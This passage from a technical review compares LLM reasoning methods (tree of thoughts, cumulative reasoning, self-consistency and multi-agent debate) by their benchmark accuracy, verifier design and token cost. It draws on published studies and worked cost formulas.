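*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that does check partial solutions. Its best-known test is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, a first step could be 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, a model proposes several continuations and rates whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The program keeps only the five most promising partial solutions.

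With tree of thoughts, GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 9% for a vote over 100 chains of thought. The quality of the proposals mattered more than that of the ratings. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated, but 31% with the roles swapped. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues found that, at equal budgets, tree of thoughts still beat self-consistency on this game with GPT-4 but did worse with GPT-3.5.

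Each branch of the tree uses only its own history. If one branch found that Rock is not a monkey and another found that Rock is a monkey or a bird, neither could conclude that Rock is a bird without deriving the other's statement again. Cumulative reasoning keeps both statements in a common store. This advantage mostly disappears in the Game of 24, where every step uses up two numbers and partial solutions from different branches cannot be combined. There, cumulative reasoning differs mainly in its search, which adds one partial solution at a time and can return to any earlier one.

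### The argument that it does at least as well

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, cumulative reasoning is at least as likely to reach the correct conclusion as tree of thoughts, which is at least as likely to do so as self-consistency. They consider a problem with two steps. Let p₁ be the probability of getting the first step right, and p₂ the probability of getting the second right after a correct first step. With n independent chains, self-consistency succeeds with probability at most

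1 − (1 − p₁p₂)ⁿ

Tree search with n attempts at each step, and a perfect check after each, succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − p₁)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − p₂)ⁿ]

If p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of getting each step right, are both 0.5 and n is 3, the chance of success is 57.8% for a chain and 76.6% for tree search. A chain has to get both steps right in the same attempt, whereas tree search can fail twice at each step and still succeed. Cumulative reasoning has the same formula as tree search, but its probabilities may be higher because the proposer has more accepted statements to work from. If those statements raise p₂ to 0.6, the chance of success rises to 81.9%.

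The proof assumes that the verifier is nearly perfect and that the problem has only one correct path. It also assumes that extra accepted statements never make the next correct step less likely. The comparison with tree search depends almost entirely on this last assumption, because if cumulative reasoning is at least as likely to get each step right, it must be at least as likely to get them all right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not behave this way, and a longer context can distract a model, as in the debates with extra debaters. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to check steps and reread accepted statements.

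### The original results

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. Self-consistency used 16 samples on the logic benchmarks and 100 on the Game of 24. FOLIO-wiki is the part of FOLIO based on Wikipedia pages, LogiQA comes from Chinese civil-service exams, and ProofWriter contains computer-generated deduction problems.

| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Tree of thoughts | Cumulative reasoning |
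|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO-wiki | 534 | 85.02% | Not tested | 87.45% |
| FOLIO validation set | 204 | 68.14% | 69.12% | 69.11% |
| LogiQA | 179 | 40.43% | 43.02% | 45.25% |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 69.33% | 70.33% | 71.67% |
| Game of 24 | 100 | 9% | 74% | 98% |

Cumulative reasoning has a large lead only on the Game of 24. On FOLIO-wiki, it answered 13 more questions correctly than self-consistency, and on LogiQA about nine more. On the FOLIO validation set, it tied with tree of thoughts and beat self-consistency by two questions, a small margin given that, according to *Prove What You Can* (2026), earlier researchers had identified 22 faulty examples in the set. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) produced the results for the validation set, LogiQA and ProofWriter in *DetermLR*, where they ran cumulative reasoning as a baseline for their own method.

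Zhang and colleagues also removed 74 ambiguous, inconsistent or mislabelled questions from FOLIO-wiki. On the remaining 460, cumulative reasoning scored 98.04% and self-consistency 96.09%, a difference of nine questions.

On 500 MATH problems, cumulative reasoning scored 54.2%, compared with 48.8% for a chain of thought. When the program also fed earlier answers back to the model as hints, the scores rose to 58.0% and 53.8%. With Python to run calculations, cumulative reasoning reached 72.2%, compared with 60.8% for ToRA, another method that uses code.

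The MATH experiments are weaker evidence for the three-role design. In the published example without code, the model writes hints, then poses and answers simple questions, with no separate verifier. The version with Python puts the whole procedure into one structured prompt. The experiments also lacked a self-consistency baseline, so extra computation could explain some of the gain.

### Visited states are not tokens

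On the Game of 24, cumulative reasoning visited 14.86 states per puzzle, while tree of thoughts visited 61.72. A state is a position reached in the search, such as the set of numbers left to combine. The count shows how much of the puzzle a method explored, but one state can take far more computation than another.

Token counts from Yao and colleagues show that methods visiting the same number of states can generate very different amounts of text. One hundred direct answers and 100 chains of thought both count as 100 states, but the direct answers took 1,800 generated tokens per puzzle and the chains took 6,700. Tree of thoughts visited far fewer states but still generated 5,500 tokens. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that tree of thoughts uses four model calls per state, one to propose a step and three to rate it.

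Cumulative reasoning also needs several calls per state. On the Game of 24, the proposer uses one call and the verifier uses two, one to check the arithmetic and one to judge whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. At these rates, cumulative reasoning would make about 45 calls per puzzle and tree of thoughts about 247. Rejected proposals would add to cumulative reasoning's total, but it probably still made fewer calls on this game.

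It is less clear whether cumulative reasoning uses more tokens than self-consistency. On LogiQA, cumulative reasoning averaged 17 states and self-consistency 16, but a state may not take the same number of tokens in each method. Cumulative reasoning has to propose and check each step, with calls that reread the premises and a growing list of accepted statements. On the other hand, a full chain of thought in self-consistency generates more text than a single step.

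Sun and colleagues measured running time, which is a closer measure of the computation each method actually uses. Cumulative reasoning took 99.7 seconds per question, compared with 142.9 for tree of thoughts. They also found that cumulative reasoning needed about four steps to produce one useful new statement on FOLIO and LogiQA.

### What the verifier contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on FOLIO-wiki with GPT-3.5. They removed the verifier and also turned off the random selection of premises for the proposer to combine.

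| | Random premises | No random selection |
|---|---|---|
| With verifier | 73.03% | 68.73% |
| Without verifier | 64.23% | 67.23% |

Removing the verifier from the full method lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, to slightly below the 64.61% of a single chain of thought. Without random selection, removing the verifier lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, a difference too small to be reliable on 534 questions. A likely explanation is that random selection gives the proposer more varied starting points but also leads to more bad deductions, which the verifier has to remove. The test did not hold the number of calls constant, so some of the verifier's benefit may come from the extra computation.

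### What the same model can miss

A verifier built from the proposer's model may misread a premise in the same way as the proposer. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples contains such an error. The premises state that anyone with room for dessert has room for broccoli, that everyone at Luis's dinner party has room for dessert, and that Mauricia has no room for broccoli. Together, they imply that Mauricia was not at the party. Yet GPT-4 generated an intermediate statement that everyone at the party, "including Mauricia", has room for dessert, and the verifier apparently accepted it. GPT-4 still gave the right answer because the question was about Allison.

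Such errors matter more when later steps depend on them. Suppose a proposer is right 70% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 40% of wrong ones. Then 84% of accepted steps are correct. If errors are independent, a derivation with six accepted steps, like the one about Rock, is free of mistakes only 35% of the time. If the verifier accepted just 5% of wrong steps, the derivation would be free of mistakes 87% of the time.

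Verifier accuracy also varies with the type of reasoning. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), model verifiers were right 98% to 100% of the time when judging reasoning about causes, but only 20% to 60% in the hardest category, "compositional grounding".

Code avoids some of these errors. A Python interpreter reliably rejects a wrong calculation, but it cannot check whether the calculation fits the question. In the cookie problem, it would accept 4 × 12 = 48 even though each batch contains two dozen cookies. *VeryTrace* (2026) therefore uses code to check calculations and a language model to check whether each deduction follows from its stated premises. In *ProofGap* (2026), a model proposes steps in a formal language and a deterministic checker tests them. This checker is close to the near-perfect verifier in the theorem, but an accepted proof must also pass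 a separate check of its meaning.

A verifier can also leave a step undecided when code cannot determine whether the step is correct. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) lets a model mark a step as verified, flawed or open. The model marks a step as open if it finds no definite error but cannot fully justify the step, whereas Zhang and colleagues' logic verifier has to choose between valid and invalid.

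### Independent tests

In *LogicTree*, He and Roy (2025) tested cumulative reasoning on five logic benchmarks with newer models. They checked the proofs by hand and counted an answer as correct only if every step supporting it was valid.

| Model | Chain of thought | Cumulative reasoning | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.2% | 56.1% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 75.5% | 83.1% |
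| Llama-3.3 70B | 73.6% | 74.6% | 83.4% |

Cumulative reasoning beat a single chain of thought with all three models, but tree of thoughts beat cumulative reasoning by 7.6 to 10.4 points, although the theorem ranks them the other way round. He and Roy attribute this to the random choice of premises, which often gave the proposer statements that did not combine. Each new step also started from the whole store instead of the latest result, so the model tended to derive the same facts again. Because the number of steps was limited, some proofs remained unfinished.

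A different team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested the methods with Qwen2.5-32B in *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework*. Cumulative reasoning averaged 65.5% over four logic benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for chain of thought and 68.2% for tree of thoughts. It beat chain of thought by 3.2 points on FOLIO and by 4.6 on ProverQA, whose problems need six to nine steps, but trailed by 12.2 points on PrOntoQA and 4.8 on ProofWriter. On RepublicQA, a set of abstract statements drawn from philosophy, cumulative reasoning scored 57.0% and chain of thought 72.0%.

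Both teams were comparing cumulative reasoning with their own methods and may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Neither team included self-consistency, so these studies do not show whether cumulative reasoning still beats it with newer models.

### Successors

The most direct successors keep the store of accepted statements but choose more carefully which ones to combine. *DetermLR* ranks premises by their relevance to the hypothesis, then looks for others that combine well with the top-ranked one. Its verifier also checks that each new statement is useful and not a repeat. With GPT-4, it scored 54.2% on LogiQA and 75.5% on the FOLIO validation set, 8.9 and 6.4 points above cumulative reasoning. Replacing the ranking with random selection lowered the scores to 47.8% and 70.6%, removing most of that lead.

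*LogicTree* combines a shared store with tree search. It starts from one fact, selects a rule that the fact at least partly satisfies, and searches the store for any other facts the rule needs. For example, it could start from "Rock is not a monkey", select the rule that every animal is a monkey or a bird, and then look up whether Rock is an animal. GPT-4o averaged 95.6% with this method on He and Roy's five benchmarks.

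In *On the Diagram of Thought* (2024), Zhang, Yuan and Yao, three of the inventors of cumulative reasoning, have one model write the proposals, criticisms and final summary in a single sequence. This avoids coordinating separate calls, but the critic then shares the proposer's context as well as its model.

Developers have also trained models to do more of this work themselves. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) describes process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps and can guide a model during training and when it answers. In He and Roy's tests, o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, averaged about 88% without any of these schemes, while GPT-4o with cumulative reasoning averaged 75.5%.

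## How do the five schemes differ in structure and token cost?

The table compares the five schemes in roughly the forms their inventors tested. Any of them can run with more agents, samples or steps.

| | Self-consistency | Debate before a judge | Multi-agent debate | Round-table discussion | Cumulative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 5 to 40 samples | Two debaters and a judge | Three agents | Three agents | Three roles |
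| Models | One | One, or a weaker model as judge | Copies of one | Different | One |
| Roles | None | Two opposing sides, judge | None | None | Proposer, verifier, reporter |
| Rounds | One | One to three | Two or three | First answers, then up to three more | Steps instead of rounds |
| What agents read of others' work | Nothing | The arguments so far | The others' last answers | Last answers, explanations and confidences | The proposed or accepted steps |
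| Aggregation rule | Majority vote | Judge's decision | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Reporter's answer |
| Calls per question | One per sample | Two per round, plus one per ruling | Agents × rounds | 3 to 12 | Two per proposed step, plus one |

The number of calls understates the cost of every scheme except self-consistency, because later calls have to read what earlier calls produced.

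### How researchers classify the schemes

Four published classifications all separate self-consistency from multi-agent methods. But they use different criteria, so the category of cumulative reasoning would depend on the classification used.

Chen and colleagues sort methods by the number of agents and the number of models. They class self-consistency as a single-agent method without feedback, and both kinds of debate as multi-agent methods with a single model. Their round table is the only method they compare that uses several agents and several models. They also distinguish it by its use of confidence and of explanations chosen to persuade. Cumulative reasoning would belong with the debates, since one model plays all three roles. This classification describes a particular set-up more than a scheme, because a debate with a different model as judge would fall into another group.

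*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes standalone models, single agents that work with tools, and systems of several agents. Self-consistency fits the standalone group, where a model generates several candidates and a further step ranks or refines them. The survey describes agents in multi-agent systems as having distinct roles and exchanging messages, which fits cumulative reasoning better than a debate among peers with identical prompts. But it also lists debate as an established pattern, alongside "generator-evaluator", which closely resembles the proposer and verifier in cumulative reasoning. It divides communication between agents into collaborative and adversarial. Peer debate and the round table are collaborative, and debate before a judge is adversarial.

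In selecting studies for their review, Motger and colleagues counted a method as multi-agent debate only if at least two agents discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes self-consistency, which the review mentions only as a prompting method. It probably excludes cumulative reasoning too, because the criteria rule out one-directional feedback and agents that pass along the results of separate subtasks. A verifier that only accepts or rejects a step gives one-directional feedback. The reviewers admit that the boundary is fuzzy. When two of them judged the same papers independently, their agreement averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

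Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies methods only by what each model call can read. "More samples" covers methods that combine the answers of independent calls by a fixed rule, such as self-consistency. "More thinking" covers a single line of calls, each reading only the question and that line's earlier output. "More agents" covers any method in which a call reads another line's output. It includes peer debate, the round table and debate before a judge. It also includes Loo's variant of self-consistency, because a second model reads the samples to pick the most consistent answer.

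Cumulative reasoning can be classed as a multi-agent method or as a longer chain of thought by a single agent. It is multi-agent if the proposer and the verifier count as separate lines of reasoning, because one reads the other's output. But the calls also form one sequence on one model, much like a long chain of thought with built-in checks. A fair comparison should therefore include both a vote over sampled answers and a single agent that uses the same number of tokens on one longer chain of thought.

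### How uniform practice is

Most researchers design their debates similarly. The agents are usually copies of one model, and Motger and colleagues found that the connections between agents stayed fixed throughout the debate in 88.7% of approaches. Agents could draw on the current debate in 94.7% of approaches, but had a memory that lasted from one debate to the next in only 2.7%. GPT models appeared in 78.1% of approaches. The reviewers finished searching in July 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about newer work.

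Roles vary more. A judge appeared in 38.4% of approaches, a summariser in 21.9% and a leader who manages the discussion in 17.2%. Only 6.0% had a verifier, the role that cumulative reasoning depends on. Agents had different personas, such as opposing stances or fields of expertise, in 53.6% of approaches and the same persona in 44.4%.

The weighted vote used in round-table discussion is also rare. Among approaches with a formal rule for settling the answer, 5.2% used a weighted vote and 20.6% required consensus.

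Most commonly, agents share answers by reading all the others' messages in full, which uses many tokens. Yet Motger and colleagues found that researchers rarely report token use or waiting time alongside accuracy, so readers often have to work out these figures themselves.

### The token cost of multi-agent debate

One sample costs c + l tokens, where c is the length of the prompt and l the length of the answer. In the first round of a debate, each of K agents uses the same amount. In every later round, each agent reads the prompt again, reads the K − 1 answers that the others wrote in the previous round, and writes a new answer. Over T rounds, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates a total of

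KT(c + l) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)l

The first term pays for the calls themselves, and the second for reading the other agents' answers.

If a prompt has 200 tokens and each answer has 300, one sample uses 500 tokens. In a debate with three agents and two rounds, the first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second, each agent reads the prompt and the other two agents' answers (200 + 600 tokens) and writes 300 more, so the round uses 3,300. The total is 4,800 tokens, enough for 9.6 independent samples. A debate with five agents and three rounds uses 19,500 tokens, enough for 39 samples. A vote over five samples, one per agent, would use about an eighth as many tokens as that debate.

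Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the size of a vote with the same number of tokens:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = l/(c + l)

Here r is the share of a sample's tokens that belong to the answer. For five agents and three rounds, the formula gives a total equivalent to between 15 samples, when the prompt is much longer than the answer, and 55, when the answer is much longer than the prompt. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi on MMLU-Pro, a debate of that size with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 19,571 tokens per question, about 22 times the 874 tokens used by one sample. The formula gives that ratio if answers made up about 18% of each sample's tokens. A vote over the five first-round answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the debate.

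When models reason at length before answering, a debate uses more tokens overall but compares better with a vote, because the other agents usually read only the final answer. In a small exploratory test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, deepseek-r1:14b put 94% of its characters into private thinking. If each call in the worked example also generated 3,000 tokens of private thinking, one sample would use 3,500 tokens and the five-agent debate 64,500. The debate would then use as many tokens as about 18 samples instead of 39, since reading the others' answers would account for a smaller share of the total.

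**Keeping the full history.** Some programs show each agent every answer from every earlier round, including its own. In round t, an agent then reads K(t − 1) answers. Adding this up over all agents and rounds gives

KT(c + l) + ½K²T(T − 1)l

The number of rounds is now squared, so doubling the rounds roughly quadruples the number of tokens the agents read. The table gives total tokens for five agents with the same prompt and answer lengths, and the equivalent number of samples in brackets.

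| Rounds | Agents read the last round only | Agents read the full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 (5) | 2,500 (5) |
| 2 | 11,000 (22) | 12,500 (25) |
| 3 | 19,500 (39) | 30,000 (60) |
| 5 | 36,500 (73) | 87,500 (175) |
| 10 | 79,000 (158) | 362,500 (725) |

By round ten, each agent with the full history has to read 45 answers, or 13,500 tokens, before it writes anything.

Published token counts sometimes indicate which version an experiment used. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a full exchange among five agents over four rounds used about 126 times as many tokens as a single chain of thought. If the agents had read only the previous round, the formula gives at most 80 times as many, so they probably kept earlier rounds in their context. In the debates of Wang, Li and colleagues, eight agents each read two others' answers. Going from three rounds to 14 multiplied the tokens by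 4.6, almost exactly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is consistent with agents reading only the previous round.

Adding agents uses many more tokens even without the full history, because the amount they read from each other grows with K(K − 1). Doubling the group from three to six over two rounds raises the total from 4,800 tokens to 15,000. If the six agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, the total is 9,600.

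### What the other schemes cost

Self-consistency with n samples costs n(c + l) tokens, which grows in proportion to n.

In a debate before a judge, each debater reads the transcript so far. Over T rounds, two debaters use 2T(c + l) + T(2T − 1)l tokens, and a judge who rules once at the end uses another c + (2T + 1)l if the ruling is as long as an argument. The number of rounds is squared here too, but only two agents add to the transcript. The prompt can use more tokens than the arguments. Khan and colleagues' debaters needed a story of about 7,000 tokens, so in six turns over three rounds they would read about 42,000 tokens of story.

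A round table uses about as many tokens as a peer debate with the same number of agents, plus the material that Chen and colleagues add to the prompts. Each model reads eight persuasive examples, four for each of the other two models. Token use also depends on how soon the models agree. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the round-table models agreed on every question by the third discussion round, while debating copies of one model still disagreed on 13% of questions after the fourth.

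Each call in cumulative reasoning generates only a short text, but its prompt repeats the premises. The proposer's and reporter's prompts also repeat the accepted statements. Each rejected proposal adds two more calls.

The next table applies these rules to the same 200-token prompt and 300-token answer. It assumes that the round table's examples add 800 tokens to every prompt, and that in cumulative reasoning each statement has 30 tokens and each verdict has five. These lengths are invented rather than taken from experiments, so the table shows only how the schemes compare in token use.

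| Set-up | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens generated | Total | In samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 10 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Judge, one round | 3 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 | 4.8 |
| Judge, three rounds | 7 | 7,700 | 2,100 | 9,800 | 19.6 |
| Peer debate, 3 agents, 2 rounds | 6 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 4,800 | 9.6 |
| Peer debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds | 15 | 15,000 | 4,500 | 19,500 | 39 |
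| Round table, all agree at once | 3 | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 | 7.8 |
| Round table, three discussion rounds | 12 | 20,100 | 3,600 | 23,700 | 47.4 |
| Cumulative reasoning, six statements, none rejected | 13 | 3,410 | 510 | 3,920 | 7.8 |
| Cumulative reasoning, four attempts per statement | 49 | 12,500 | 1,140 | 13,640 | 27.3 |

The last row uses roughly the rate that Sun and colleagues measured on FOLIO and LogiQA. The number of tokens cumulative reasoning uses therefore depends heavily on how good the proposer is. The number a round table uses depends on how often the models agree from the start, so it uses the fewest on questions where discussion can help least.

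### Reading, generating, price and waiting time

Counting only generated tokens can greatly understate a discussion's token use. In the table, the one-round debate before a judge generates three times as many tokens as a single sample, but its total is 4.8 times as large. Liang and colleagues' figure of 2.46 times a single chain of thought covers only generated tokens, so it leaves out the tokens used to read the transcript.

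Total tokens can overstate how expensive debate and cumulative reasoning are relative to sampling. A model can process prompt tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones one at a time, and providers usually charge more for generated tokens. If a generated token costs five times as much as a prompt token, the five-agent debate is equivalent to 22 samples by price, compared with 39 by total tokens, and the longer version of cumulative reasoning is equivalent to 11, compared with 27. Both still cost more than a ten-sample vote, though cumulative reasoning only slightly.

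With caching, a provider can store the processed form of text that opens several prompts and reuse it at a lower price. Self-consistency benefits easily because all its prompts are identical. If the model processes the 200-token prompt once, ten samples take 3,200 tokens instead of 5,000. In a peer debate, each agent reads a different set of answers, so the prompts may match only as far as the end of the question. A full history is better suited to caching because each round adds new text to the end of an unchanged transcript. Much of the quadratic growth is then in cheaper tokens. Different models cannot reuse one another's processed text, so a round table saves less. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends recording cached and uncached tokens separately and reporting both the raw and billed counts.

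**Waiting time** depends on how many calls must run one after another. All the samples in self-consistency can run at once, so the wait is about as long as the slowest sample. A peer debate with three rounds takes three calls in a row if the agents answer simultaneously, and each round lasts as long as its slowest agent takes. If five agents speak in turn, the same debate takes 15 calls in a row. Both arrangements are common. Motger and colleagues found simultaneous answers in 47.0% of approaches and turn-taking in 42.4%. A three-round debate before a judge takes seven calls in a row if the debaters alternate. In cumulative reasoning, nearly every call depends on the one before, so the 49 calls in the table would run one after another, although most are short.

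### Measured token counts

Debate can use more or fewer tokens than self-consistency, depending on how many samples self-consistency takes. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a three-round debate with a vote over 64 samples. The table gives the average tokens per question.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B: debate | Vote | Mixtral 8x7B: debate | Vote | Mixtral 8x22B: debate | Vote |
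|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2,155 | 11,917 | 1,462 | 8,066 | 5,346 | 29,616 |
| GSM8K | 1,392 | 9,574 | 1,463 | 6,601 | 5,714 | 24,672 |
| GSM-Hard | 3,031 | 16,725 | 1,478 | 11,668 | 9,251 | 74,544 |

The 64-sample vote used between 4.3 and 8.1 times as many tokens as the debate. But Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that five or ten samples usually produce most of the gain. On MATH, one sample from Llama took about 186 tokens, so ten would have used about 1,860, slightly fewer than the debate. The result therefore doesn't show that debate generally uses fewer tokens than voting.

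Across the nine comparisons, the debate used as many tokens as 8 to 15 samples. Under the formula, three agents debating for three rounds would use at least nine samples' worth of tokens, even if reading the others' answers added almost none. Where the debate used less than that, the agents probably wrote shorter answers than in the vote, or fewer than three took part.

Xie and colleagues also measured how many tokens communication adds to their own method, ECON. A coordinating model writes a short strategy, several agents answer without reading one another's work, and the coordinator combines the answers. Small trained networks adjust how each agent samples its answer. ECON used 21.4% fewer tokens than the three-round debate on average. Letting the agents exchange information in full raised token use by 42.4% and performance by 1.1%. Having the coordinator send detailed strategies that included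 an answer raised token use by 112% on average.

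## Do the discussion schemes beat self-consistency at the same budget?

In most published tests, they do not. With the same number of model calls or tokens, a vote over independent samples usually does about as well as a debate, or better, though one study from 2026 found the opposite. Nearly all of these tests used debate among copies of one small or medium-sized model.

### The first challenges

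Du and colleagues originally compared a debate that used six calls with a vote that used three. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same prompts and three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, but used all 1,319 test questions instead of 100 and let self-consistency generate as many answers as the debate.

| Answers generated | Self-consistency | Multi-agent debate |
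|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | No exchange yet |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Adding one round of debate among the three agents raised the score 0.7 points above the three-sample vote, while adding three more independent answers raised it 2.8 points. With nine answers each, voting scored 5.2 points higher than debate, a difference of about 69 questions, which is far too many to be chance. Debate also used more tokens, because the agents had to read one another's answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate works more like another way of reaching agreement among samples than like mutual criticism.

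In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to five benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense and questions that require several facts. They capped each method at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Debate used six agents for three rounds, or 18 calls. Self-consistency usually won, but on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different articles, it did about as well as the alternatives.

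The six agents first answered independently, so debate and self-consistency were identical up to the sixth call. After that, accuracy rose more slowly with further debate than with further samples. The gap was wider when Wang and colleagues counted tokens instead of calls, because each later round adds text to the agents' prompts.

In *Should We Be Going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) studied how much debate depends on its settings by running each method in many configurations and reporting its best and median scores. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who extracted their results for the *PACE* audit, used the medians, which indicate how a method does without careful tuning. The extracted results cover three kinds of debate and one method in which a model reads and refines a set of samples, each on seven benchmarks. Across these 28 combinations, the four methods scored the same as a single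 agent on average and 2.1 points below self-consistency. They beat self-consistency in six combinations.

Chess problems are a clear exception to the average result. All four methods beat the single agent on them, with an average accuracy of 25.5% against 18.0%. None of the methods beat the single agent on CIAR, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers introduced by Liang and colleagues. The extracted tables do not match token budgets, so the study is better evidence about typical settings than about equal budgets.

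### Newer tests against voting

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open-weight models from eleven developers, most with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They chose small models because these still make enough mistakes on the benchmarks for debate to correct. Three copies of each model debated for three rounds, following the procedure of Du and colleagues. For comparison, each model also generated nine independent answers, and a program selected the majority answer. The table gives average accuracy over the 23 models, with 100 questions per benchmark.

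| Benchmark | One agent | Debate | Nine-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three benchmarks where the models had room to improve. It tied with self-consistency on those three and lost to it by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The two methods generated nearly the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens and took 1.6 times as long. Even where the two tied, debate is therefore the worse choice for anyone who also pays for input tokens.

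Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that could affect other studies. Some debate transcripts exceeded the software's context limit without triggering a warning. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average before the researchers corrected this, and the two were level afterwards. The problem arose with models that write long reasoning, so results from such models need to be checked for this error whether or not they favour debate.

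Copies of one model might be too alike to help one another. To test this, the researchers wrote reasoning personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and gave each model the three whose internal representations in that model differed most. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 78.3% to 73.9% on CommonsenseQA. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy even more on average, by 4.2 to 7.3 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so the personas themselves seem to have caused the loss, not the variety among them. Debate among different models also scored slightly below a vote among those models.

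*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang et al., 2025) allowed every method at most 16 generated answers and divided these between agents and rounds in three ways. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's extraction, debate averaged 74.7% on MATH-500 and self-consistency 77.0%. Debate also trailed on the AIME competition, with 12.7% against 14.5%, even though voting often fails on hard problems, where most samples are wrong. Debate was ahead in seven of the 42 comparisons, six of them on AIME.

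*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the team that developed cumulative reasoning) reports worse results for debate, based on tests of five debate systems with four models on nine benchmarks. In the same extraction, the systems averaged 5.8 points below a single chain of thought and, on the seven benchmarks with a voting baseline, 7.3 points below self-consistency.

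Those averages include some breakdowns, such as AgentVerse scoring 75 points below a single call in its worst case, which suggests it did not work with that model at all. Even so, the debate systems beat self-consistency in only 19% of comparisons. The study did not match tokens or cost, but that cannot explain why a debate would lose to a single call.

Peer debate also did much better than judged debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combines the results from Smit and colleagues with those from Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, giving 35 comparisons with self-consistency for each kind. Peer debate in the style of Du and colleagues trailed self-consistency by 3.0 points on average. Liang and colleagues' version, in which two sides argue before a judge, trailed by 11.2 points and was ahead in only 9% of cases. Li, Yu and colleagues also measured losses for judged debate in 2026. An average over all "debate"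 systems therefore understates how well peer debate does.

### One agent that keeps working

A single agent can also use a debate's budget of extra calls or tokens to reconsider its own answer instead of voting.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared peer debate with isolated self-correction. In both conditions, ten copies of a model answered and then revised twice, and a program took the most common final answer. Both groups received the same kind of revision prompt, but the debating agents read their nine peers' answers and reasoning before each revision, while the isolated agents saw only their own previous answer.

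In tests of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard and difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic, debate was no more accurate than self-correction in any configuration. It also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Self-correction was a weak method in 2023. Huang and colleagues found that two rounds of it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0%, because the model changed more right answers than wrong ones. Li, Yu and colleagues found in 2026 that reflection raised accuracy for a newer model, so the method may now be harder to beat. The isolated agents in this experiment also had the benefit of a vote among ten.

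Two features of the set-up limit the result. The program shortened each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, which saved tokens but may have removed a step that another agent needed. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested two of the three models on samples of only 100 questions, where the margin of error is nearly 10 points, though they tested Qwen on up to 1,017.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems given the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers. It uses two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted results for four models at six budgets between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens.

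Averaged over all budgets, debate was 0.2 points ahead of the single agent. That lead came entirely from the smallest budget, where both methods ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, debate was 1.4 points behind on average. In 31 of the 48 comparisons, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With a sufficient budget, a single agent therefore did about as well as debate or slightly better. The comparison matched the methods on thinking tokens and did not count the text that the debating agents had to read.

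### A result in favour of discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that discussion did better than self-consistency at the same budget. They tested 34 configurations of four methods (self-consistency, self-refinement, multi-agent debate and mixture-of-agents) with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

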